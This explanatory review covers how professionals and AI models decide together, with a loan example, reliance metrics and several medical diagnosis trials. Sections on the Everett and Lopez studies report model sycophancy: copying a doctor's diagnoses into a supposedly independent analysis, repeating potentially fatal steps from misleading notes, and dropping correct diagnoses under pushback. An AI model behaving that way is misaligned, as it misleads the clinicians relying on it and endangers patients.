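# How professionals and AI models reason together in medicine, finance, law and education

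## What it means for a professional and a model to reason together

Human-AI decision-making is the field of research and practice in which an AI model advises a person who makes the final decision. Doctors use such advice when they read scans, loan officers when they assess applications, judges when they set bail, and teachers when they mark essays. Older systems mostly produced a score or a label. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also give reasons for an answer and respond to an objection in ordinary English with a new one. A professional can therefore argue with the advice before acting on it. Researchers want to know whether this improves the decision. They usually test for *complementarity*, which means that the pair decides better than either would alone. If a doctor improves with a model's help but still does worse than the model by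 itself, the pair fails this test.

### One loan application

Suppose a baker asks a bank for £40,000 to expand. Before seeing any advice, the loan officer reads the file and writes down a provisional decision to approve the loan, because the shop has traded for nine years and has plenty of orders. The model, given the same file but not the officer's answer, estimates a 22% risk of default and recommends refusal. Keeping the two judgements separate at this stage guards against *anchoring*, the tendency of both people and models to be swayed by the first answer they see.

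The officer then reads the model's *rationale*, the reasons it gives for its answer. These are that the baker's income fell by a third last year and that the baker made two loan payments late. The officer replies with a *critique*, an objection to a particular step, fact or weighting. The officer objects that income fell because the shop closed for four months while it moved premises, so last year's total is a poor guide to next year's. A letter from the landlord, which was not in the model's data, confirms the dates. The model recalculates without the closed months, and its estimate drops to 12%. The bank refuses anything above 10%, so the model still recommends refusal. Its revised rationale adds a detail the officer had missed, that the first late payment came before the closure. After considering this, the officer lends £25,000, which is an *override*, a final decision that differs from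 the model's advice. The officer files a record of both first answers, the critique, the revision and the reason for the smaller sum.

With a bare recommendation, the officer would have seen only "refuse, 22%" and could only have accepted or rejected it. An override would have rested on a hunch that the model had something wrong, and the officer would have missed the early late payment. Under full automation, the refusal would have gone straight to the baker, and the landlord's letter would have played no part. The case for automation is serious because it is cheaper and because, wherever the model alone is more accurate than the pair, the officer's involvement makes decisions worse on average. Institutions often keep a person involved anyway because they want a human to retain control.

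Some computer scientists want to build the exchange between professional and model into the software. In *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026) describe a system that recommends a drug on two grounds: the symptoms match a certain condition, and the drug treats that condition. A physician adds that the patient has a contraindication, a reason the drug would be unsafe. This counts against the second ground, so a separate program recalculates which arguments still hold, and the recommendation can change. The language model only drafts the arguments, while a fixed procedure works out what follows from them. An ordinary chatbot offers no such guarantee that it changed its answer because of the new fact rather than because the user insisted.

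In *Rationalize*, Dasgupta, Battula and colleagues (2026) make a related proposal to replace the thumbs-down button with feedback that names the fault, such as a wrong assumption, incomplete evidence or a missing consequence. Neither paper tests its proposal in a trial, and Vasileiou and colleagues themselves ask whether inspecting and correcting a model's arguments might take longer than doing the work alone.

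### What a rationale can look like

The simplest form is a *factor list*, which names the inputs that weighed most in the answer, such as income trend (strongly against) and years in business (mildly in favour). For text or images, the equivalent is a set of highlighted words or regions. When the model is a simple formula, the list comes directly from its arithmetic. For more complex models, separate software estimates the weights afterwards, so the list is approximate. The loan officer would have learned from a factor list that income counted heavily against the baker, but not that the model was treating four months of closure as ordinary trading.

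Language models can also write an *explanation after the answer*. The model has already answered "refuse" and then writes a paragraph to support it. The paragraph is easy to argue with because it reads like a colleague's memo, but a model can write equally fluent support for a wrong answer.

A *reasoning trace*, also called a chain of thought, is the set of intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. These steps become part of the input the model uses to produce its conclusion. In a good trace, the officer could find the line where the closed months went into the annual total. Traces can be long, though, and a busy professional may not read one to the end.

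None of these forms is sure to be *faithful*, meaning that it reports what led the model to its answer. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that for someone deciding a single case, faithfulness matters less than whether the rationale lets them check the answer. Their clearest example is a maze. If a model claims that a route exists and draws it, anyone can follow the line and see whether it runs through a wall. Highlighted words in a hotel review, by contrast, may show which words influenced the model, but the reader still cannot tell whether the review is fake. The baker's loan is more like the hotel review, because nothing in the file can prove that the baker will repay. The officer could still check parts of the rationale, such as the date of a late payment.

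### How two parties know they have understood each other

Psychologists studied this problem in human conversation long before chatbots. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, argued that a contribution requires a speaker to say something and both people to establish that the listener has understood it. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call this process *grounding*. One person presents something, and the other accepts it by showing evidence of understanding. In one of their recorded examples, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She repeats "have a car?", he confirms, and she answers no. He had not succeeded in asking the question until he confirmed what she had heard.

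People aim for understanding that is "sufficient for current purposes", since perfect understanding is unattainable. The standard therefore depends on the purpose. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number back to the operator more than 70% of the time, but few people repeat gossip back to the person telling it. Speakers also want positive evidence of understanding, not just the absence of a complaint. This evidence can be a nod or a reply that makes sense only if the listener has followed.

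*Shared understanding* here means that each party knows what the other concluded, why, and where they still differ. For a model, "knows" need only mean that its later output takes the other's reasons into account. In the baker's case, a new estimate that leaves out the right four months is much stronger evidence of this than a reply of "good point" would be. The parties don't have to agree, and the officer and the model ended with different answers.

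Models have been unreliable partners in this process. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) had one partner describe twelve similar-looking baskets over text chat while the other picked them out of sixteen, over four rounds. Pairs of people improved from 80% correct to over 90% and needed fewer words each time. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, accuracy began at 85% and fell by about 15 points a round. The model sometimes took the baskets in the wrong order and kept rewording descriptions that had already worked. This result may well depend on the model's ability and settings. The researchers had switched off GPT-5.2's extended reasoning to keep its replies quick. With reasoning on, two copies of the model working together finished the fourth round above 90%, but the team ran each of those settings at most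 twice.

Surface signs can also mislead. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) point out that a model can repeat its partner's terms without any shared plan. Feeling understood may even do harm. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 members of the public everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Half of them first answered two clarifying questions from the assistant about their preferences. Those people felt better understood, spent less time checking the reply, and accepted more replies unchanged, including replies that broke a requirement stated in the task. Errors got through more often in the part of the decision that a question had covered. For example, the assistant might ask who would install the lock, honour the answer, and still miss the installation deadline.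 Professionals working in their own field may be warier, but a loan officer could plausibly read less carefully after the assistant asks two sensible questions about the baker.

### Questions of fact and questions of value

A *domain judgement* concerns fact or technique. A *normative judgement* concerns what matters or what is fair. Every profession mixes them:

| Profession | Domain judgement | Normative judgement |
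|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Is this shadow on the scan a tumour? | How many needless biopsies is one extra cancer found worth? |
| Finance | How likely is this applicant to default? | How many wrong refusals is one default worth? |
| Law | How likely is this defendant to miss the court date? | How much risk justifies jailing someone whom no court has convicted? |
| Education | Is this step in the pupil's proof valid? | How much credit does a sound method earn when the answer is wrong? |

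A single recommendation can hide the fact that it combines an estimate of risk with a judgement about which errors are worse. Suppose a bank treats one default as being as bad as *k* wrong refusals, and let *p* be the chance that an applicant defaults. Lending is the better choice when *p* × *k* is smaller than 1 − *p*, or *p* < 1/(*k* + 1). The baker's bank refuses above 10%, so it is behaving as if one default were as bad as nine wrong refusals. A bank that set *k* at four would have a cut-off of 20% and would lend to the baker, whose estimated chance of default is 12%, even though the two banks could agree on every fact in the file. If the model outputs only "refuse", the officer cannot see whether to dispute the estimate or the cut-off. If it gives them separately, the officer can accept the 12% and question whether one default is as bad as nine wrong refusals.

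Vasileiou and colleagues would have the person decide the goals and values and the model connect claims to evidence. This division is sensible, but a person who never sees the cut-off cannot do their part. People and models can also agree on a decision but disagree about the reasons for it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) treats agreement with an adviser's decision separately from agreement with its value-based reasons. It cites earlier evidence that people scrutinise a model's reasoning less once they agree with its conclusion.

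### Keeping score over 100 cases

The standard measures of reliance need a right answer to compare against, so they apply only to domain judgements. Suppose a professional and a model separately judge the same 100 yes-or-no cases and then confer.

| First answers | Cases | Pair ends right | Pair ends wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 68 | 68 | 0 |
| Only the person right | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Only the model right | 17 | 12 | 5 |
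| Both wrong | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 84 | 16 |

Alone, the person scores 68 + 7 = 75 and the model scores 68 + 17 = 85. Someone who picked the right answer whenever the two differed would score 92. The person keeps their own answer in 4 of the 7 cases where only they were right, and switches to the model's in 12 of the 17 where only the model was right, so the pair scores 68 + 4 + 12 = 84. This is nine better than the person alone but one worse than the model alone, because the person's overrides correct four of the model's errors and replace five of its correct answers with wrong ones.

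*Over-reliance* means accepting the model's advice when it is wrong. Here the person gave up a correct answer in 3 of 7 cases, or 43%. *Under-reliance* means rejecting the model's advice when it is right, which happened in 5 of 17 cases, or 29%. Many studies instead report how often the person made the right choice, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formulas. "Relative AI reliance" is the share of cases in which the person accepted correct advice, here 12 of 17, or 71%. "Relative self-reliance" is the share in which the person kept a correct answer despite wrong advice, here 4 of 7, or 57%.

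Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments. Ten counted only cases where person and model initially disagreed, as above, and ten used an older convention that counts every case. Under the older convention, the eight cases that both got wrong also count as over-reliance. The same behaviour then gives an over-reliance rate of 11 of the model's 15 errors, or 73%, while the under-reliance rate falls to 5 of its 85 correct answers, or 6%. The narrower count seems fairer to the person, who would have made those eight mistakes without the model. A reader comparing two trials has to check which convention each one used.

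Cruder measures track how people move towards the model's answer, but not whether they were right to move. The *switch fraction* is the share of disagreements in which the person moved to the model's answer, here 15 of 24. For numerical answers, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the *weight of advice*, which measures how far someone moves towards the advice. A teacher who gives an essay 60, sees the model's 70 and settles on 64 has moved four-tenths of the way.

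The usual definitions have a deeper problem. They judge people against perfect choice, which would score 92 here but is usually impossible because nothing in a file shows which of the 24 disagreements the model got wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the best average score that a rational chooser could get from the information available. If that information gave no clue about where the model was wrong, the best policy would be to follow it in all 24 disagreements and score 85. By that standard, a person who follows it in only 15 relies on it too little, even though the conventional count gives the same person an over-reliance rate of 43% or 73%. The paper avoids this contradiction by separating the loss from following the model too often or too rarely overall from the loss from following it in the wrong cases.

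The person in the example had some skill at telling good advice from bad. Following the model in 15 disagreements picked at random would have given about 13 right answers out of 24, and the person got 16. But deferring to the model every time would have given 17, so the pair still did worse than the model alone.

Better models make it harder to improve results by overriding them. Overriding can add at most the seven cases that only the person got right. If a stronger model cut those to two, perfect overrides would gain only two points, while a person who habitually rejected five good recommendations would lose five.

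Discussion can also help by correcting some of the eight cases that both got wrong. If talking through the reasons corrected just two of them, the pair would reach 86 and pass the model. Choosing between two existing answers can yield at most 92, but discussion can exceed that limit because it can produce a new answer. In yes-or-no cases, however, two wrong answers are always the same, so a pair that confers only when it disagrees will never revisit those eight cases.

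### What researchers hoped explanations would do

The early hope for "explainable AI" was that when a model was wrong, its explanation would look wrong too, and the person would catch the error. Several experiments found that people decided better with explanations, but the model alone usually did better still. In one test on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 51%, the model 87% and the team 75%. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, therefore matched the model's accuracy to that of their 1,626 participants, who judged the tone of reviews or answered law-school admission questions. The teams did better than either the people or the model alone, but explanations added no measurable benefit beyond showing the model's confidence. They made people more likely to accept its advice whether it was right or wrong. However, in five maze studies with 731 people,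 Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found that explanations reduced over-reliance when checking them took much less effort than solving the maze. A highlighted path that visibly crossed a wall helped, while turn-by-turn directions did not, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023). Fok and Weld tabulated 29 experiments and credited explanations with making the team better than either member alone in five. In all five, the explanation let people verify the answer. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations that included examples made people better at switching to correct advice but worse at keeping their own correct answers.

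Later work has not overturned those findings. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points, but people overrode wrong advice about as often with them (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). Almost all of this evidence comes from people with no professional stake in the task. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, who had no information of their own about the case to weigh against the model's figures.

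## A diagnosis trial in which doctor and model compare separate assessments

Doctors' training might help them get more from a model's advice than lay volunteers do. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested this with 50 US doctors in late 2023. Half used the usual sources, such as Google and the clinical reference site UpToDate. The other half also had the ordinary chatbot version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.

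The doctors had an hour to work through up to six *vignettes*, each a written summary of a real patient's history, examination and test results. For each one, they listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely, and proposed up to three next steps, such as further tests. Graders marked each answer out of 19 without knowing which group it came from.

The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, notes that this excludes a large benefit but not a modest one. Surprisingly, GPT-4 working alone, with a prompt the researchers had written and refined, had a median score of 92%.

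Goh and colleagues suggested that doctors might need training in how to prompt a model, or that hospitals could write the prompts for them. They also suggested that a chatbot might help more if it pointed out findings that did not fit the diagnoses under consideration. The trial tested none of these ideas, but several of the same researchers then built a system based on them and tried it on the same six vignettes.

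### How the exchange worked

For *From tool to teammate* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues recruited 70 US doctors between December 2024 and January 2025. Almost all worked in internal medicine, and 39 were still in specialist training. The researchers used GPT-4 with a long set of standing instructions and did not retrain it.

The researchers randomly assigned 43 of the doctors to use the model as a second opinion. These doctors first wrote a complete answer using ordinary resources, then pasted the vignette and their answer into the system. The model had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's view. It gave five ranked diagnoses and seven next steps, more than the doctor had to supply, because the researchers wanted to broaden the doctor's thinking. It then compared the two assessments in a table. Each row named a diagnosis, showed whether the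 doctor, the model or both had proposed it, and briefly listed the evidence for and against it. The doctor could question any of this before revising or keeping the original answer.

The other 27 doctors used the model as a first opinion. They pasted in only the vignette, read the model's assessment and then wrote their own answer. The comparison table was optional for them.

### What the scores showed

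Doctors using only conventional resources averaged 75%. Those who also used the model averaged 82% when its assessment came second and 85% when it came first. The model alone averaged 87%. The paper's abstract gives 90% for the model alone, which appears to be its median of 89.5%, rounded. The other figures are means, so 87% is the comparable figure.

Both groups therefore did better than doctors without the model, but they failed the test of complementarity because neither did better than the model alone. The shortfall was not statistically significant, but the model-alone figure comes from only 30 answers, too few to show that the pair was just as good. Grading those answers also took some guesswork, because the model had not ranked its seven next steps and the graders marked the first three.

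The order of opinions made no clear difference to the overall score. Doctors who saw the model's opinion first scored 3 points higher, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 7.6, and the researchers had planned the trial to detect a gap of 10. Order did seem to matter for the final diagnosis and next steps, which the paper calls "clinically actionable" decisions, where doctors who saw the model's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher.

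The actionable decisions carry only 4 of the 19 marks, but they matter most to a patient. Among the second-opinion doctors, scores on these decisions rose by about 0.6 of a mark (15 percentage points) after the advice. That was nearly half of the rise in the total score, which was about 1.3 marks. Much of the improvement on them came from correcting poor answers. Actionable scores rose in 52 of 146 cases, and in eight of those the doctor went from no marks to all four.

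In 12 cases (8%), the actionable score fell after the doctor saw the advice. The losses were small, at one mark in 11 cases and two in the other. The 8% is a share of all cases, including the many in which the model was right and unlikely to mislead the doctor, so it is not an over-reliance rate.

In another trial, reported in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered questions, read an answer with cited sources from a system built on Meta's Llama 4 Scout, and then answered again. They replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 23 of 736 decisions (3%). But when they had started out right and the system was wrong, they gave up the right answer in 17 of 48 decisions (35%).

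### Anchoring in both directions

Everett and colleagues suspect that a model's answer is more persuasive to a doctor who has not yet formed a view, as an earlier radiology study found. Their scores cannot show whether this happened. When the model is better than the doctor on average, being pulled towards its answers raises the average score and does harm only in the cases the model gets wrong. We would therefore expect the first-opinion group's higher actionable scores whether those doctors had anchored on the model's answers or had thought well with its help.

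A small study of hormone disorders gives some reason to doubt that making a diagnosis before seeing a model's protects a doctor's independence. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, gave doctors 82 difficult cases and a purpose-built medical model called PULSE, which also searches the research literature. Five junior specialists made their own diagnosis and then reviewed the model's. Another three junior specialists and three trainees saw its output alongside the case from the start. Accuracy was similar, at 48–56% for the first group and 45–62% for the second. But the first group's final answers followed the model's more closely, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.88, against 0.29 to 0.75 for the second. If doctors simply anchored on the first answer they had, the opposite would be expected. Perhaps doctors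 who have already committed to an answer mark it against the model's, while those who see the case and the output together use the output as a source of ideas. The groups were tiny, differed in seniority and were not randomly assigned, so the evidence is weak.

The evidence that the model anchored on the doctor is more direct. During the Everett trial, the person running the sessions noticed that the model's "independent" analysis often looked like the doctor's answer. The researchers then took 29 cases from each group, matched by vignette, and counted how often the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses. This happened in 3% of cases when the model had not seen the doctor's answer, the baseline rate without any influence, and in 48% when the doctor had pasted the answer in. For next steps, the figures were 24% and 52%.

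The researchers thought of this check only after seeing the transcripts, and the sample covers just two of the six vignettes, so the exact percentages are uncertain. A gap this large is still hard to attribute to chance, and its cause is easy to see. A language model's output depends on all the text in its input, and an instruction to disregard the doctor's answer does not remove that answer.

Everett and colleagues connect the drift to *sycophancy*, the tendency of models to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly. Sycophancy is especially harmful in a second opinion, because a doctor who finds all three of their own diagnoses on a supposedly independent list will feel more confident, even though the model may have copied them. Repeating those three diagnoses also leaves only two of the list's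 five places for anything the doctor missed.

Some of the same researchers ran a larger follow-up study, *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026). They first ran material from the trial through GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from the same family. When the model could see the doctor's answer, the share of runs in which the two had at least three diagnoses in common rose from 8% to 79%. The researchers then tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 published cases, adding notes from an imaginary doctor who had missed the correct diagnosis. With the notes, GPT-4o listed the correct diagnosis 30 percentage points less often. The drop was 10 points for GPT-5 with extended reasoning switched off, 2 to 4 points for GPT-5 at higher reasoning settings, and close to zero for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

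The misleading notes also proposed next steps, and expert raters judged that some of these could kill the patient. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps at least once over 20 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro on its high setting repeated 11%. Models therefore differ widely in how much they drift towards the doctor's view, and the 48% in the trial is a poor guide to how a newer model would behave.

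A simple precaution that works with any model is to run the vignette through it before it sees the doctor's answer, then compare the two answers. The doctor can still write an answer first, as long as it stays out of the model's input. Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the model's view first when a model is prone to agree. They also found that adding a sentence saying the doctor was not confident in their reasoning helped. In the three models they tried this on, it recovered the correct diagnoses lost to bad notes and kept the benefit of good ones.

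### A correction about a fever

In one exchange from the trial, the model said that a patient had a fever, and the doctor objected that the vignette did not say so. The model replied, "You're absolutely correct", and explained that the patient felt feverish but had a temperature of 99.6°F (37.6°C), below the usual threshold for a fever of 100.4°F (38°C). It added that the distinction mattered for interpreting the patient's symptoms.

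The doctor's critique was especially useful because it named one false statement that anyone could check against the case. A fever points towards infection and certain inflammatory diseases, so an error about it could distort the whole list of diagnoses. The model accepted the correction and said that it mattered, but the quoted reply doesn't include a revised list or show what the correction changed. The loan example, in contrast, included a recalculated estimate.

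The agreement itself proves little, because models of that generation changed their answers after almost any objection. Lopez and colleagues tested this by having a simulated doctor argue with each model after it had chosen a diagnosis. GPT-4o switched every time when it was wrong and the doctor argued for the right answer, and 97% of the time when it was right and the doctor argued for a plausible wrong one.

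Versions of GPT-5 that reasoned at length had the opposite fault. They abandoned a correct diagnosis only 6–7% of the time, but they accepted a valid correction only 26–28% of the time. Their resistance to bad arguments makes them safer with a mistaken doctor, but also harder for a good doctor to correct. Across the models tested, those that were easier to correct were often easier to mislead. Newer models have since replaced these, and the percentages may have changed considerably.

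Giving reasons did not have a consistent effect either. GPT-5 without extended reasoning gave up a correct diagnosis in 46% of runs when the doctor's wrong suggestion came with supporting reasons, and in 17% when it came with none. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up the correct diagnosis less often with reasons (43% of runs) than without (74%). A doctor cannot assume that a model will respond to an objection as a colleague would.

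Many doctors in the trial never raised an objection. In the second-opinion group, 14 of 43 wrote nothing to the model beyond the required vignette and answer, though all 14 changed something in their answers after reading its output. In the first-opinion group, 3 of 27 wrote nothing further. The system also failed to display the comparison table, which was meant to show disagreements, in 10% of second-opinion cases.

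### Did the new workflow cause the gain?

Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement to their tailoring of the model for collaboration, not to a better underlying model. They base this on a comparison with the 2024 trial, which used the same vignettes and marking scheme. Doctors without AI scored about the same in both trials, and so did the model alone, with medians of 92% in the first and 89.5% in the second. Access to a plain chatbot added 2 points in the first trial, and the new system added 7 to 10 in the second.

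The inference is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of two groups of doctors recruited a year apart. The researchers did not give any of the 2025 doctors a plain chatbot, which a proper test would have required.

In the second trial, a year later, 39% of the doctors used generative AI at least weekly, compared with 16% who used a language model that often in the first. Everett and colleagues report that first-time users made up 32% of the earlier group and 8% of their own. The table in Goh and colleagues lists 16% who had never used a language model and another 12% who had used one once. By those figures the share still fell, but by less. People who use chatbots every week have probably learned to paste in the whole case and ask follow-up questions. In the 2024 trial, the more experienced users gained an estimated 5 points from GPT-4 and the others lost half a point, but both estimates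 were very imprecise.

Instruction may have helped too. Each session in the second trial opened with a live demonstration of how to enter a case, and the facilitator stayed available throughout. In a trial by Qazi and colleagues in a lower-middle-income country, doctors took a course in using AI before they were tested. Those who had a model's help scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those who didn't, a far larger gain than in either American trial.

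Even if the new system caused the improvement, doctors may have improved because they read a good answer, rather than because of the comparison and critique. The system ensured that the model received the full case and that the doctor saw a complete, organised answer. Consistent with this explanation, the first-opinion doctors, for whom the comparison table was optional, did at least as well as those who got it automatically. The 14 doctors who never discussed the case also revised their answers.

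A French-led trial of kidney cases comes close to testing that explanation. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 97 clinicians to work with or without a suggestion from GPT-5. The suggestion was fixed text that appeared after the clinician's first answer, and clinicians could not chat with the model. Those who saw the suggestion included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% for the group without AI. A prepared answer was therefore enough to produce a large gain, though the comparison group could not consult other reference sources.

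The same trial shows a weakness in Everett and colleagues' baseline. Their 75% comes from the second-opinion doctors' own first answers, not from a separate group, so the rise to 82% includes any gain those doctors would have made by reviewing the case without AI. Doctors who know that advice is coming may also put less effort into a first answer. In the kidney trial, clinicians in the AI group scored 25.4% before they saw the suggestion, compared with 37.2% for the separate group. Their gain was 32 points over their own first answers but 20 over the separate group's score.

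The distortion is probably smaller in the Everett trial, because its baseline is so close to the 74% that a separate group scored on the same vignettes in 2024. The second-look problem also doesn't affect the first-opinion result, since those doctors answered only once.

### Later trials, live consultations and real patients

Four of these trials allow a comparison of doctors alone, doctors with a model, and the model alone. The scores come from different tests, so they can be compared across a row but not down a column. The model-alone figure for the dermatology trial was calculated from its published counts.

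| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 chatbot (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, customised GPT-4 (means) | 75% | 82% second, 85% first | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues, Llama 4 Scout with cited sources | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-5 suggestion | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

In every row the model alone scored highest. In the kidney trial, most of the shortfall arose because clinicians relied too little on GPT-5. In 178 cases the clinician's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right, but clinicians corrected themselves in only 85 of them. They changed only one of 69 correct first answers after seeing a wrong suggestion.

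The dermatologists in the trial by Chanda and colleagues were less resistant to bad advice. When they had been right and the system was wrong, they gave up the right answer in 15 of the 23 decisions where they thought a cited source supported the system, but in only 2 of the 25 where they saw no such support. Checking the sources helped them reject unsupported errors but did not protect them from errors that looked well supported.

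Vignettes leave out a large part of a doctor's work, because they present the relevant facts already gathered and sorted. They may also favour the model, since models train on many texts written in that style. Results like those in the table therefore give only limited support to the argument that models should diagnose alone.

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, removed some of that advantage. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, who revealed information only when asked. In about half, an assistant built on GPT-4o followed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. It had no access to the written case, so it depended on the doctor to draw out the facts. The correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three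 in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. Consultations with the assistant took 10.7% longer. Doctors could not use outside references in either condition, and at least one of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

To check for over-reliance, the study also ran the assistant during the consultations without AI, hidden from the doctors. When its leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could not see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 38.8% of the time, because they and the model were prone to the same mistake. Doctors who could see it did so 55.8% of the time, but the 17-point difference was not statistically significant. The 38.8% rate suggests that much apparent deference to a wrong model is shared error, which a study without such a comparison would count as over-reliance.

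In the largest test, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya in 2025. Clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma, provided most of the care, and the researchers randomly assigned 103 of them to work with or without a tool based on GPT-4o. The tool read the officer's notes during the visit and commented without being asked, showing a red alert when something looked wrong or harmful. Critique went only from the model to the professional. An earlier study of about 40,000 visits in the same network, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), had linked an almost identical tool to fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment.

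In the randomised trial, expert reviewers judged that officers with the tool more often recorded an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan, but patients did not clearly benefit. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate slightly favoured the tool, but the researchers' plausible range, from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, included no effect. Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better anyway, so improved decisions have little room to reduce treatment failures.

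The reviewers also examined 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. The officers followed the advice fully in 20%, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the reviewers considered the officer's response justified in only 28%.

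## A radiology trial of three ways to explain a diagnosis

Clinical officers in Kenya often ignored correct alerts, while dermatologists in another trial followed wrong advice when a cited source seemed to support it. Both problems might depend on how a model explains its advice. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving radiologists the same model's advice in three formats.

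The 101 US radiologists had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed the same 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, a multiple-choice quiz for doctors, but had to write their own diagnoses instead of choosing from a list. Each case had about 55 words of history and one or two CT or MRI images. The researchers randomly assigned 24 radiologists to work without advice and the rest to see advice from GPT-4, which was a diagnosis alone for 24, a ranked list of five diagnoses for 30, and a step-by-step rationale for 23. The advice was fixed text that included the model's mistakes, and the radiologists could not question the model about it.

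The paper dates the experiment to late 2025. That must be an error, because a preprint from March 2025, *The Effect of Medical Explanations From Large Language Models on Diagnostic Decisions*, contains the same results. The experiment used an early-2024 version of GPT-4, which is far weaker than current models.

### One case in three formats

One case concerns a 59-year-old woman with four days of pain and inflammation in her right eye, which had been blind for several years. Scans showed a mass in the eye socket, many masses in the liver, swollen lymph nodes and abnormal areas in the spine. Surgeons removed the eye to relieve her symptoms and obtain tissue for diagnosis. She had uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts in the middle layer of the eye.

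For the *bare diagnosis*, the researchers gave GPT-4 the prompt "Diagnose the patient." It replied with three sentences. The first two restated the scan findings, and the third concluded that the woman had metastatic cancer (cancer that has spread), probably from the right eye and possibly from a melanoma there. This format often included a line or two of support, so "bare" is a slight exaggeration.

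For the *step-by-step rationale*, the prompt was "Diagnose the patient and explain step-by-step." GPT-4 correctly diagnosed metastatic melanoma of the eye and gave six supporting points. One was that years of blindness suggested a long-standing disease in that eye, such as a melanoma, which could have spread. Another, headed "Pathological Confirmation", said only that surgeons had removed the eye to get tissue. The case includes no result from that tissue, so the heading is unsupported.

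For the *ranked list*, GPT-4 put metastatic carcinoma first, followed by lymphoma, pseudotumour (a non-cancerous inflammation), sarcoma and sarcoidosis, with a short comment on each. The list omitted melanoma, the correct diagnosis, so a radiologist who chose any of the five would have been wrong. GPT-4 listed spread from elsewhere in the body as a possible cause of the mass in the eye, but the cancer had started there.

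Spitzer and colleagues call the step-by-step format a chain of thought, but in this example the diagnosis comes before the steps, so the rationale explains an answer already given rather than recording the reasoning that led to it.

### What the scores showed

| Format | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no advice (95% confidence interval) | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
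|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 65% for the first item, 80% for all five | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step rationale | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

The last two columns show ranges because the researchers separated cases where the model's explanation was correct from cases where it was not. For the ranked list, "followed" means that the radiologist gave the first item as the diagnosis.

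Only the step-by-step rationale produced a clear gain over working without advice. It also beat the ranked list by 9.7 points (3.2 to 16.3) and the bare diagnosis by 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2). The comparison with the bare diagnosis matters most for judging the value of an explanation, but it is less certain because its interval almost reaches zero.

The model alone did better than every group of radiologists, so the pairs again did not achieve complementarity. Even the radiologists who read the step-by-step rationales would have scored higher by copying the model's diagnosis every time.

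### Did the rationale help doctors catch errors?

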